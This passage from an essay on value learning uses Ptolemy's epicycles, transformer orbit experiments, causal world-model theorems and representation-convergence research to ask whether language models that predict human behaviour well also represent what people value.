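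*Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses* (1985) calculates that one or two extra epicycles could have made the models of the time match Tycho's observations. But astronomers did not fit circles to the data the way Fourier's theorem allows. *From Kepler to Ptolemy 1*, an essay on the history of astronomy, describes the idea that Ptolemy was doing early Fourier analysis as "Good math, bad history".

The correction matters for the comparison with language models because an unlimited sum of circles can fit any observed path, so its success isn't evidence about the heavens. Ptolemy's model had few circles and could easily have failed, and it worked as well as it did partly because it had captured something real about the heavens.

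### The true ratio in Ptolemy's Mars

Suppose that the Earth and Mars move around the Sun in circles, at steady speeds and in the same plane. Let the orbits have radii R_E and R_M, and measure time in days. The position of Mars as seen from Earth is Mars's position minus the Earth's:

R_M e^(2πit/687) − R_E e^(2πit/365)

This is exactly one large circle plus one small one. The large circle is Mars's orbit, which takes 687 days, and the small one is the Earth's orbit, which takes a year. The minus sign only moves the starting point half a turn around the small circle. In Ptolemy's model, the epicycle's center also takes 687 days to go around the deferent. The line from that center to Mars stays parallel to the line from the Earth to the Sun's average position, so it turns once a year. His epicycle represents the Earth's motion around the Sun, although he thought the Earth did not move.

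If so, the epicycle and the deferent should have the same relative sizes as the two orbits. Ptolemy gave the deferent a radius of 60 and the epicycle a radius of 39.5, a ratio of 0.658. By Kepler's third law, the size of an orbit is proportional to its period to the power of two thirds, so Mars's orbit is (687/365.25)^(2/3) = 1.524 times as large as the Earth's. The true ratio is therefore 1/1.524, or 0.656, which is within about 0.3 percent of Ptolemy's.

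He could get so close because the size of the epicycle determines how a planet moves backward. In his units, when Mars is on the inner side of the epicycle, the deferent carries it forward by about 0.55 a day and the epicycle carries it backward by about 0.68, so it moves backward by 0.13. Its distance from the Earth is then 60 − 39.5 = 20.5, so an observer sees it move west by about 0.37 degrees a day. A smaller epicycle would slow the backward motion or remove it.

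Ptolemy's numbers for other planets also contain the sizes of their orbits. The table compares these sizes with modern values, with the Earth's orbit set to 1.

| Planet | Ptolemy's deferent and epicycle | Implied size of orbit | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 60 and 43.17 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Mars | 60 and 39.5 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Jupiter | 60 and 11.5 | 5.22 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 60 and 6.53 | 9.18 | 9.54 |

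For Venus, which is closer to the Sun than the Earth is, the deferent is instead the Earth's orbit and the epicycle is Venus's own.

Ptolemy did not interpret his numbers this way. He could observe only each planet's direction, and scaling both of a planet's circles by the same factor does not change its predicted direction. To set the scale, he later assumed that there was almost no empty space between one planet's mechanism and the next. Linton reports that this put Mars between 1,260 and 8,820 Earth radii away and the Sun at an average of 1,210. The midpoint for Mars is about four times the distance to the Sun, when it should be about one and a half times. His model contained the correct ratio, but he got the distances wrong because he did not know what the epicycle represented.

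Copernicus knew the relative sizes of the planets' orbits. His model of each planet contains the same orbit of the Earth, so rescaling one planet's circles means rescaling all the others. Gingerich considers this one of Copernicus's most striking unifications, even though it did not improve the predictions.

In the same way, a language model might contain a number that closely tracks how much a receptionist cares about the owner of a lost wallet, even if the rest of the model's account of her is wrong. Developers would have to recognize what the number measures in order to use it.

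### The false distances of Ptolemy's Moon

Ptolemy's model of the Moon shows the opposite danger. Hipparchus had built a model with one epicycle that worked at new and full moon but failed at half moon, when the Moon could be further ahead of or behind its average position than the model predicted. The Sun's gravity causes this difference, but Ptolemy reproduced it by making the center of the deferent, the large circle that carries the epicycle, move around the Earth. This brings the epicycle closer to the Earth at half moon, so it produces a larger swing across the sky.

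The predicted positions improved, but the Moon's distance now varied far too much. In Ptolemy's model the greatest distance is about 1.9 times the least, so some half moons should look almost twice as wide as some full moons. The Moon's apparent width changes by only about 14 percent. People can observe that width without a telescope, so the model was not even empirically adequate.

Linton suggests that Ptolemy may have regarded the model as a device for calculating positions, but points out that Ptolemy later treated his mechanisms as real. He used the Moon's greatest distance as the starting point for calculating the size of the universe.

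Ptolemy fitted his models of Mars and the Moon to positions in the sky, and we can't tell from the fit alone which one contains the true quantity. Mars appears to move backward because the Earth moves, so fitting its backward motion measured the Earth's orbit. The Moon's extra swing has little to do with its distance, so fitting the swing gave a false distance. We can distinguish the two cases by brightness and apparent size. Mars is brightest when it moves backward, as expected if it is closest to the Earth then. The half moon does not look larger, as it would if it were as close as Ptolemy's model implies. If developers score a model of people only on how well it predicts choices, the model could likewise be badly wrong about how strongly people feel, and developers could not tell from its score.

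### A transformer trained on orbits

Kepler found in the early seventeenth century that the planets move in ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits also learns the law that explains them. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on the planets' positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and assigned a token to each interval, so the model could predict a planet's next position by predicting the next tokens.

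The network predicted orbits almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not been trained on. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (R² > 0.9999).

The researchers developed the inductive bias probe to find out what the network had learned. A learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize in some ways rather than others when the data allow many. The probe trains the network a little further on a small artificial dataset, records how it generalizes to new cases, and repeats this with many datasets. In Newton's mechanics, the state of a solar system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies, which determine how the bodies will move. A network that relied on Newton's mechanics should treat solar systems in similar states alike and distinguish those in different states.

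Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the correct answer was a simple function of the state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

They also trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

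Given 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits, to find out what law its predictions followed. For five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was

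F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which does not depend on distance at all. When the researchers gave a much simpler program the true state of each system, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

That comparison is not entirely fair, because the simple program was given the masses. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so even someone who knew Newton's law could not calculate the force on it from its path alone. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two force measurements from every test system in the training data, which left only the distance to vary within each system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from the bodies' movements. This time they recovered the formula F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

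The probe measures how a network learns new tasks, so it can't rule out that some part of the original network calculated forces. If one did, the further training made little use of it.

In a smaller test, the researchers gave three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's position at 450 moments and the force on it at ten of those moments. They described the orbit in the prompt but did not identify the numbers to be predicted as forces. The predictions were mostly poor, although Newton's law certainly appeared many times in the models' training text. A language model can likewise correctly explain why people return wallets without using that explanation to predict what they will do.

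### Different boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello, a game in which two players place tiles on a board of 64 squares. They trained five types of network on lists of moves from 20 million games. The move to which a network assigned the highest probability was legal at least 99 percent of the time, which might suggest that the network tracks the state of the board.

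The probe gave weaker results. The researchers scored how consistently a network gave the same answer when different sequences of moves led to the same board, with 1 for perfect consistency and 0 for a network with no information. The transformer scored 0.70, and an identical network never trained on games scored 0.71. The transformer scored 0.62 at distinguishing different boards, and the untrained network scored 0.84.

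But training on games did help with other tasks. After further training to judge which color had more tiles on the board, the transformer was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for a network that had not first been trained on games. The transformer must have learned something useful about the board, even if the probe did not detect it.

The researchers suspected that the networks had learned just enough about the board to identify the legal moves. When they trained one to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right moves. All five types of network were also more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. They made the same kind of mistake in a simpler task, following a marker along a line with five positions. The marker can move either way from the three inner positions, and the networks tended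 to confuse these with each other.

People also do the same thing for different reasons. One receptionist writes to the wallet's owner out of kindness, and another because a security camera is recording. A network trained only to predict whether receptionists write to the owner could treat the two the same. It would need to distinguish them to predict what each would do if the camera were broken.

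### Why one transformer learns Kepler and another Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure with orbits came from the network's design. A transformer starts training with no information about which of the 7,000 intervals are neighbors. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, the best linear formula for recovering a coordinate from its token's internal code reached an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate the distances it needs to calculate gravity.

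Liu and colleagues therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But small errors then built up as the network made new predictions from its earlier ones, and planets crashed into the Sun or flew away. Adding a little random noise to the positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With both changes, it predicted orbits better than the best version that used tokens, but it still did not learn forces accurately.

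What it learned depended on how many past positions it could see. Under Newton's laws, the current position and the one before it are enough to predict the next, if the steps are short:

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

Gravity determines the acceleration, so a network given only two positions has to estimate gravity to predict well. A network given a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. The researchers tested how well linear formulas could recover the quantities describing gravity and those describing the ellipse from the networks' internal activity.

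| Positions visible | R² for gravitational force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network that was given a hundred positions also made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. Someone choosing between the two networks by their predictions would have picked the one that represented the cause less accurately. This counts against the idea that pressure to predict well always pushes a model toward representing the causes.

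Unlike Ptolemy's model, the network had learned a true description of the planets' paths, which are ellipses. Similarly, a language model with a long record of someone's choices could correctly learn that she usually repeats her last choice, and predict her next one without working out what she wants. Centaur's success at predicting people from sequences of choices alone suggests that this happens.

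The experiments used one planet at a time and the same gravitational pull from the Sun in every system, so force depended only on distance. The formulas show that the network contains information about force, but not that it uses that information. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that has learned Newton's law would generalize to very unfamiliar situations.

The reply shows that transformers can learn the right mechanism, but its remedy would be hard to apply to people. The researchers limited the network to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Nobody knows the corresponding restriction for human behavior, and a model given only a person's last two actions would lack most of the evidence about what that person cares about.

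### The argument among neuroscientists

Neuroscientists now face a similar question about networks trained on recordings of brain activity. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* (Zador, 2026) argues that AI is separating prediction from understanding. In the twentieth century, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley wrote equations with only four variables that both predicted a nerve cell's electrical signal and explained how the cell fires. A transformer trained on brain recordings may predict the activity of thousands of cells without helping anyone understand what the circuit does.

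Zador holds that understanding depends on compression, which means accounting for many observations with a short description. Newton's law of gravitation covers orbits, tides and falling apples, so people can apply it to cases nobody has observed. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained could predict points of light in the sky, but nobody could use it to send a rocket to the moon. Zador also repeats the story that astronomers kept adding epicycles. Gingerich's calculations contradict that story, but Zador's argument doesn't depend on it.

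The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* is more optimistic about what such networks learn. It points out that they can partly generalize across species, brain regions and tasks, which suggests that brain activity follows rules a machine can learn. It leaves open whether people will be able to understand those rules.

Some researchers look inside neural networks to learn how they work. *How Neural is a Neural Foundation Model?*, a 2025 study of a leading model of the visual system, examines the model's artificial neurons much as a physiologist would examine real ones. Thomas Serre and his colleague Pavlick, at Brown University, study AI models that may reproduce a person's behavior or brain activity. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026), Pavlick says that finding out how these models work "under the hood" could help explain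 the brain. On this view, an accurate model is worth studying in search of an explanation, but its accuracy alone does not explain the brain.

Zador concedes that the public may not mind the lack of understanding if predictions alone lead to better drugs and treatments for seizures. That is reasonable for medicine, where doctors can check whether the seizures stop. It applies less well to value learning, because there may be no equally clear sign that a system has misjudged what people want.

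### How far the comparison applies to people

The orbit experiments show that a network can predict almost perfectly without relying on the causes of what it predicts, so accurate prediction does not always require representing those causes. The experiments do not show that language models lack such representations, and people differ from planets in ways that affect the comparison.

Human behavior may have no compact law. Gravity follows one short formula, so five different formulas, none of which matches it, are a clear sign that a model has not learned the law. What a receptionist does with a wallet depends on her upbringing, her mood, local customs and how busy the desk is. People may partly be a patchwork of special rules, so a correct model of her might look much like one too. Finding such a patchwork inside a language model would therefore be weaker evidence that it has the wrong mechanism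 than it was for the orbit transformer.

Vafa and colleagues could check the network's forces against Newton's because they had created the solar systems themselves. Nobody can supply a similar table of what each person really values, so researchers could fail to recognize a correct representation of those values or accept a false one.

Language models, however, learn from much more varied data. The orbit transformer was trained only on positions, and Ptolemy's lunar model had to match little besides positions. If Ptolemy had also had to predict the Moon's apparent width every night, he would have had to change or abandon his model. Text records what people do, regret and pay for, how they explain themselves, and how others judge them. A model that has to predict all of this has fewer ways to be accurate with the wrong mechanism.

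More varied data helps only if it includes cases where rival explanations predict different behavior. A million more stories about receptionists who return wallets in front of a camera would not distinguish kindness from fear of being caught, but a few stories about broken cameras might. The strongest defense of the claim that accurate prediction implies learned values relies on cases like these, where something changes the causes of behavior and the model must still predict what people do.

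## The case that good prediction requires representing causes

A model that has learned only surface regularities should predict badly once something changes the causes of behavior. If a model keeps predicting well through many such changes, it seems reasonable to conclude that it represents the causes. Philosophers of science have long made similar arguments, and since 2024 computer scientists have proved theorems that make parts of the argument precise.

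### Predictions that would otherwise be a miracle

In 1975, Hilary Putnam called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle", which gave the best-known argument for realism its name. Musgrave, in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, reads the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Rain explains why the streets are wet, but saying that everything looks as if it were raining only restates what needs explaining. Similarly, saying that a language model predicts receptionists' behavior as if it represented their motives doesn't explain why its predictions are correct.

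Van Fraassen answers that the success of current theories needs no explanation, because scientists discard the unsuccessful ones, much as natural selection removes badly adapted animals. This argument fits language models even better, since training adjusts a network until its predictions are good. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* points out that we can still ask why a particular theory succeeds. Training explains why a network does well on text like its training text, but not how it handles cases unlike any it was trained on.

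Many realists therefore give special weight to novel predictions, which concern facts that played no part in building the theory. Musgrave describes a scientist who assumes that a quantity P is a linear function of another quantity Q. She measures P as 3 when Q is 0 and as 10 when Q is 1, and concludes that P = 7Q + 3. The formula is bound to fit those two measurements, so the fit is no surprise. It would be more impressive if she then set Q to 2 and measured P as 17, as the formula predicts.

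Augustin Fresnel theorized that light consists of waves in an elastic medium filling all of space. Poisson worked out that, if Fresnel was right, the center of a small disc's shadow should be as bright as if the disc were not there. Most of Fresnel's peers thought this refuted the theory, until Arago did the experiment and found the bright spot. Worrall, in *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*, finds it hard to believe that a theory could make such a novel prediction correctly without getting something right about the world.

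Worrall is impressed by theories that predict new types of phenomena, which is a higher standard than predicting new cases of a familiar type. The transformer trained on orbits made accurate predictions for solar systems outside its training data, but these were new cases of the same type, and it failed to predict forces. GPT-4's forecasts of unpublished experiments are better evidence, although its training text described many similar experiments. A correct forecast of the wallet result before 2019, when most people expected the opposite, would have been closer to the prediction of the bright spot from Fresnel's theory.

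Some philosophers object that the argument ignores base rates. Suppose a medical test never misses a disease but also gives a positive result for 10 percent of healthy people. If one person in a thousand has the disease, only about 1 percent of those who test positive are ill. Similarly, we can't infer from a theory's success that it is probably true without knowing how common true theories are. Nor can we judge from accuracy alone how likely it is that a model of people represents the right causes.

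Worrall replies that the no-miracles argument was never meant as a calculation of this kind, and that realists should make it for one theory at a time. He also limits its scope, saying he knows of nothing in sociology or parts of psychology to suggest that their accepted theories correctly describe what underlies the phenomena. The argument is therefore weakest for theories about people.

### The relations that survive a change of theory

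Fresnel's elastic medium does not exist. James Clerk Maxwell replaced it with the electromagnetic field, and many other successful scientific theories have turned out to be false. In 1989 Worrall proposed structural realism to explain how such theories could succeed despite being false. On this view, a successful theory is probably right about how unobservable things are related, but may be wrong about what they are. Maxwell's theory, for example, retained Fresnel's account of the structure of light.

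The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) gives an example from chemistry. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, whereas Lavoisier explained burning in terms of oxygen. Both theories treat burning, breathing and the formation of metal oxides as the same kind of process, and the smelting of ore as its reverse. The phlogiston chemists were right about how these processes are related even though phlogiston does not exist.

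Musgrave similarly attributes the success of Ptolemy's theory to the true part it shares with Copernicus's, the description of how the Earth, the Sun and the outer planets move relative to each other. This suggests a weaker version of the premise that accurate prediction requires representing the main causes. A model that predicts people well in new kinds of situations has probably got some relations right, such as which considerations make people more likely to return a wallet and which goals they give up to pursue others.

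Learning the causal structure behind human behavior would be a real achievement, but it might not be enough for learning values. The account in which Nora wants to be healthy but is weak-willed has the same structure as the account with her wants reversed, and someone who wants to help her has to know which one is correct.

### Predicting cheaply

Another argument starts from the limited size of neural networks. Suppose a model has to predict what each of 1,000 people would do in each of 1,000 situations where they could keep something that isn't theirs. A table of answers would have a million entries. If people's behavior depends mostly on how honest they are and how tempting the situation is, the model could instead store 1,000 numbers for honesty, 1,000 for temptation and a rule for combining them. It could also use these to predict what a person would do in a situation missing from that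 person's record. Language models train on far more text than they can memorize, so they have to use compact representations of this kind.

Wentworth develops the idea in *Alignment By Default*. He imagines a simulation that tracks every molecule in a group of people and so needs no shortcuts. Real networks have much less capacity and must summarize. The concept of a tree, for example, leaves out the position of each molecule and the look of the bark, but keeps the information relevant to things far from the tree. Wentworth calls a concept a natural abstraction if it summarizes all the information that is relevant far away, and if the summary doesn't depend much on what counts as far away. Since any efficient predictor would benefit from such concepts, he expects many different systems to learn them. He points out that networks trained only to predict often represent trees with a single artificial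 neuron or a simple combination of a few.

He then applies this to people. The concept of a human summarizes what matters about one person to others far away. He expects values to be part of that summary, just as branching patterns are part of what we know about trees. He admits that values are a property of people rather than separate objects. He also doubts that researchers would recognize a representation of values if they found one, because nobody knows what form it should take.

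The argument gives a good reason to expect shared variables instead of a giant table, but a useful summary need not be a cause. A barometer reading summarizes much of what matters for tomorrow's weather, but moving the needle won't bring rain. In Liu, Sanborn and colleagues' orbit experiments, the network with better predictions encoded the shape of the orbit more accurately than the force behind it. GPT-4o's exaggerated correlations between attitudes may be another example. Placing every American on a line between two political camps is a simple way to predict many of their answers, but it leaves out most of what each person cares about.

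A model could also learn what people care about without learning how much they care. It would need concepts such as honesty, money and family to predict human text efficiently. Knowing how a particular person weighs them against each other helps predict far fewer sentences, so a model with limited capacity gains less from storing it.

### Agents that cope with interventions

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that under certain conditions an agent must learn causes. The agent makes a single decision, such as a bet or a diagnosis. Its utility depends on the decision and on the state of the environment, which the decision does not affect. A causal Bayesian network describes the environment, using a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes.

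Someone then intervenes on the environment, for instance by fixing a variable at a chosen value. The agent learns what the intervention was but gets no chance to practice afterwards.

Suppose the agent follows the best possible policy, and so has no regret, after any such intervention on any of the variables or any random mixture of interventions. Richens and Everitt prove that its decisions then determine the whole causal diagram and all the probabilities, for every variable that affects the utility. The result holds for almost all environments in which a change in the probabilities can change the best decision. If the agent's regret is at most δ, its decisions determine an approximate model:

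|P′(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

P is the true probability and P′ is the recovered one. The largest possible error, γ(δ), is zero when the regret δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. With more regret, the recovered diagram may lack weak causal links.

The proof uses the points at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose an agent earns 1 for betting correctly on whether a receptionist will report a wallet, and the true probability is 0.72 when the wallet holds $94.15. With probability q, an experimenter puts in that amount, and otherwise she ensures that nobody reports the wallet. The chance of a report is 0.72q, so a perfect bettor switches from "no" to "yes" when q passes 0.5/0.72, or about 0.69. An observer who sees only the bets can find this point and calculate the 0.72 from it.

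Interventions matter because correlations often fit more than one causal explanation. Suppose receptionists who feel sorry for a wallet's owner are more likely to report the wallet. Sympathy may lead them to report it, or reporting it may make them sympathetic. Records of sympathy and reporting cannot always show which is true, but an experiment that made some receptionists more sympathetic could. An agent that bet well on the result of every such experiment would have to get the direction of causation right.

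This is the best support for the premise about causes, because it applies to any agent that meets the conditions, whatever its design. It also fits the orbit experiments. The transformer in those experiments never had to predict what would happen if someone changed a planet's mass or the law of gravity, so it could do well without learning forces.

### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace interventions with goals. Their agent acts over many steps in an environment with finitely many states, all of which it can observe. It can get from any state to any other, and the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ does not change over time. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent is competent if,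 for every goal of depth at most n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

They prove that the agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable or can pursue longer goals. If the true probability is 0.5, the goal depth is 101 and the agent achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.075. Increasing the depth to 10,001 reduces that limit to 0.0075. Even an agent that achieves only 10 percent of the best possible success rate must contain an accurate model if its goals are long enough. Rare events are harder to recover, because the error can exceed the probability itself. With the first agent, an estimate of a true probability of 0.01 could be off by 0.015.

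This proof also uses switching points. For example, a robot might have to choose between two goals, having at most k of its next 100 button presses open a door or having more than k do so. If the button works 70 percent of the time, a competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is well below 70 and "at most k" when k is well above 70. The value of k at which its choice switches therefore shows roughly how often the button works.

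In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models on average even from agents that failed completely at some goals. They also proved that an agent that pursues only goals it can reach with its next action does not need a world model.

Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that when part of the environment is hidden, agents that do well on average need a memory that works like beliefs about the hidden part. This makes the results more relevant to predicting people, whose motives are hidden. But this memory has to distinguish two hidden states only if they lead to different observations in the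 agent's tasks.

The 2025 theorem supports premise 3 less than its title suggests. It shows that an agent good at reaching goals must contain a predictive model of the consequences of its actions. A language model is already a predictive model, and the dispute is about what else it contains. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two familiar problems. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their method derives a world model from a policy and a goal, so it takes as given the goal that value learning tries to find.

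Both theorems also show only that an agent's behavior contains enough information to reconstruct a model. Richens and colleagues state that they do not prove the agent uses that model, for example to plan. The theorems therefore do not establish that the agent has an internal representation as defined earlier, because the system has to use such a representation.

### Interventions on what people care about

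Text describes many interventions, in which someone changes one of the causes of behavior. For example, a paper describes how experimenters removed the key from some wallets, and the model has to predict the results. Text also describes medical trials, changes in the law and broken security cameras. Pretraining therefore gives a model more evidence about causes than it would get from a record of behavior alone.

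It still falls far short of what Richens and Everitt's theorem requires, which is low regret after interventions on all the relevant variables. If concern for the owner is one of those variables, some interventions must change it directly. Researchers can show receptionists a sad story about a lost wallet, but the story may also change their mood or their beliefs about what the experimenter wants. Nobody can set a person's concern for strangers to a chosen level without changing anything else.

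Novelists can change a character's values and describe what the character does next. In *A Christmas Carol*, Ebenezer Scrooge wakes up caring about other people and sends a turkey to his clerk's family. But this is what Dickens thought a reformed miser would do. A model that learns from many such stories learns writers' theories of how values cause behavior, which may be accurate or inaccurate.

Richens and Everitt note that even a strong incentive to learn a causal model is not enough if the training data cannot distinguish the right model from others. But they expect agents that cope with a smaller set of changes to have learned part of the causal model. This seems to describe current language models, which predict the direction of many experimental effects well but their size less well.

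Even a complete causal model might contain no variable for values. The theorem recovers causes in the terms used to describe the interventions. A scientist could describe and intervene on people's habits, social norms and brain states. An agent that handled every such intervention would need an excellent causal model of people, but nothing in that model would have to be labeled as something people want.

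The values might still be present as a combination of the other variables, as the temperature of a gas is in the motion of its molecules, but someone would have to identify that combination. Suppose Nora, who smokes every evening, also phones her mother every Sunday. In a model made of habits, the two could look much the same, each with a trigger, a strength and a pattern of brain activity, even though Nora may be glad she makes the calls and wish she could stop smoking. Her regret would also appear in the model, as another cause of what she says and does, but treating it as a sign of what she really wants requires a normative assumption.

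### Whether different models find the same concepts

If values are natural abstractions, separately trained models should represent them in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' representations converge as the models improve, even when one is trained on images and another on text. They suggest that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of the world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to the brain, treating images, text and brain activity as different projections of one underlying reality.

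Agreement between independent methods can be strong evidence. Biologists believe that certain dense bodies in blood platelets are real partly because they show up under both light and electron microscopes, which rely on different physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that such agreement is weaker evidence if people adjusted one method to reproduce the results of another. Language models have similar designs and learn from much of the same text, so they may share its mistakes.

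To measure convergence, researchers give two models the same inputs and compare their internal states. For each input, one method finds the few other inputs that each model represents most similarly, and counts how many of these neighbors the two models share. Another method, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities among all the inputs at once and gives a score up to 1.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the models converge to. Gröger and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), they found that using larger models or searching across many layers produces higher similarity scores even by chance. When they corrected for this, the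 rise in CKA with model size largely disappeared. Models still increasingly agreed about which inputs are neighbors, but not about how far apart the neighbors are.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction itself can remove the rise in CKA because of how it treats the search for the best-matching layers. They consider it an open question whether models converge beyond local neighborhoods. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) objects that nobody can judge the hypothesis until its defenders specify what counts as the same representation. Almost any two models agree on a small sample if the standard is loose enough, while models of different sizes generally can't meet a strict one.

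The most direct evidence against convergence comes from *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Average CKA, a measure of how similar two models' internal representations are, was 0.864 for networks with random parameters and 0.612 for trained ones, so training made the models less alike by this measure. Chance can inflate CKA, which may partly explain the untrained networks' high score. But the study also found that similarity between trained models was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model selects an answer. Two models could therefore represent a story about a lost wallet similarly but use different reasoning to predict its ending.

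Even the best-supported kind of convergence provides little evidence about values. Two models may both represent loyalty as closer to honesty than to wealth, yet differ on how much money people would give up to stay honest. A list of neighboring concepts doesn't include the amounts that trade-offs depend on. Comparing images and text is also less helpful here, because photographs provide separate evidence about trees but show much less of what people care about than text does. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests reading the hypothesis modestly, as a claim that models share a statistical model of whatever produces their data. For language models, what produces the data includes the habits of people who write about values.

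### Wants as real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's view leaves a smaller gap between prediction and values. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argued that a pattern in data is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every piece. He illustrated this with the Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off. A small group of squares called a glider seems to travel across the grid, although no square moves. Someone who follows the gliders can predict the grid with far less work than someone who calculates every square, but will sometimes be wrong.

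Dennett thought that beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind. We predict what people will do by assuming they are mostly rational and will act to get what they want, given what they believe. He called this the intentional stance. If it predicts well and saves a great deal of work, the desires are real, and we don't need to find a separate object in the brain for each one. A causal model made of habits and brain states would not show that people lack values, just as the rules for single squares do not show that there are no gliders.

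This test excludes some of the absurd accounts of Nora. The reward function log π(a | s) assigns a number to everything she might do, so it is no shorter than a list of her behavior, and attributing those "wants" to her doesn't make prediction easier. The same is true of the account in which she wants nothing and follows a separate habit in every situation. Dennett also excludes the account in which she pursues what she least wants, by openly making the normative assumption that people are mostly rational.

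The test does not settle whether Nora wants to smoke or is weak-willed. Dennett accepted that two observers can find different patterns in the same behavior, each with its own exceptions, and that there may be no further fact about which is right. One observer could treat Nora's talk of quitting as the exception, while the other treats her evening cigarettes as the exception. If their predictions are about equally good, Dennett's view allows both, but a helper would still have to decide whether to buy the cigarettes or hide them.

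An accurate predictor might not represent wants at all. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone, without thinking of them as wanting anything. He thought the Martians would be missing a real pattern in human behavior. A language model is much more limited than the Martians and would save a lot of computation by using that pattern, so if Dennett is right, a good predictor is more likely to represent wants. But the experiments with Centaur show that a model can also save computation by learning that people tend to repeat their last choice. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out which shortcut it uses.

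## Talk about values and representations of values

A language model could learn how people talk about values without learning what they value. This value talk includes praise, blame, excuses and survey answers. For example, nearly every job applicant would tell an interviewer that they would always return a lost wallet. A model could therefore predict an applicant's answer almost perfectly and still have no information about what that applicant would do with a real wallet.

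### Why value talk departs from values

Politeness is one reason. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inside you are many wolves*, use a model from cognitive science in which a speaker weighs telling the truth against making the listener feel good:

P(u | s) ∝ exp(α · [φ · log P(s | u) + (1 − φ) · E(V | u)])

Suppose a friend asks about a cake that the speaker thinks deserves one star out of five. That opinion is s, and u is a possible remark. P(s | u) is the probability that the friend will infer the true opinion from the remark, and E(V | u) is the number of stars the friend will infer on average. φ is the weight on truth, and α sets how reliably the speaker picks the better remark.

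If the speaker says "terrible", the friend might think there is a 0.8 probability that the speaker would give the cake one star, and expect a rating of 1.2 stars on average. "Not amazing" is vaguer, so the friend might think each rating from one to four stars is equally likely, with an average of 2.5. With α set to 1 and only these two remarks to choose from, a speaker with φ = 0.9 says "terrible" 71 percent of the time, and a speaker with φ = 0.3 says it 36 percent of the time, even though both dislike the cake equally. In the full model, speakers also care about appearing honest or kind.

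People also flatter themselves. In 1997, Daniel Batson and colleagues asked students to assign one of two tasks to themselves and the other to a stranger. One task came with a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull. The instructions said that most people think flipping a coin is the fairest way to decide. Ten of 20 students flipped the coin, and nine of those ten gave themselves the better task. If all ten had followed a fair coin, nine or more would have gotten the better task only about 1 percent of the time.

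Much of the remaining talk about values follows convention. Obituaries praise the dead for their generosity and companies announce that they care about integrity, largely because readers expect it. Some groups also write much more than others. Most of Wikipedia's editors are men, and people who rarely go online contribute little to training text. This may be one reason GPT-4.1 predicted Americans' family values better than those of people in Japan or Denmark.

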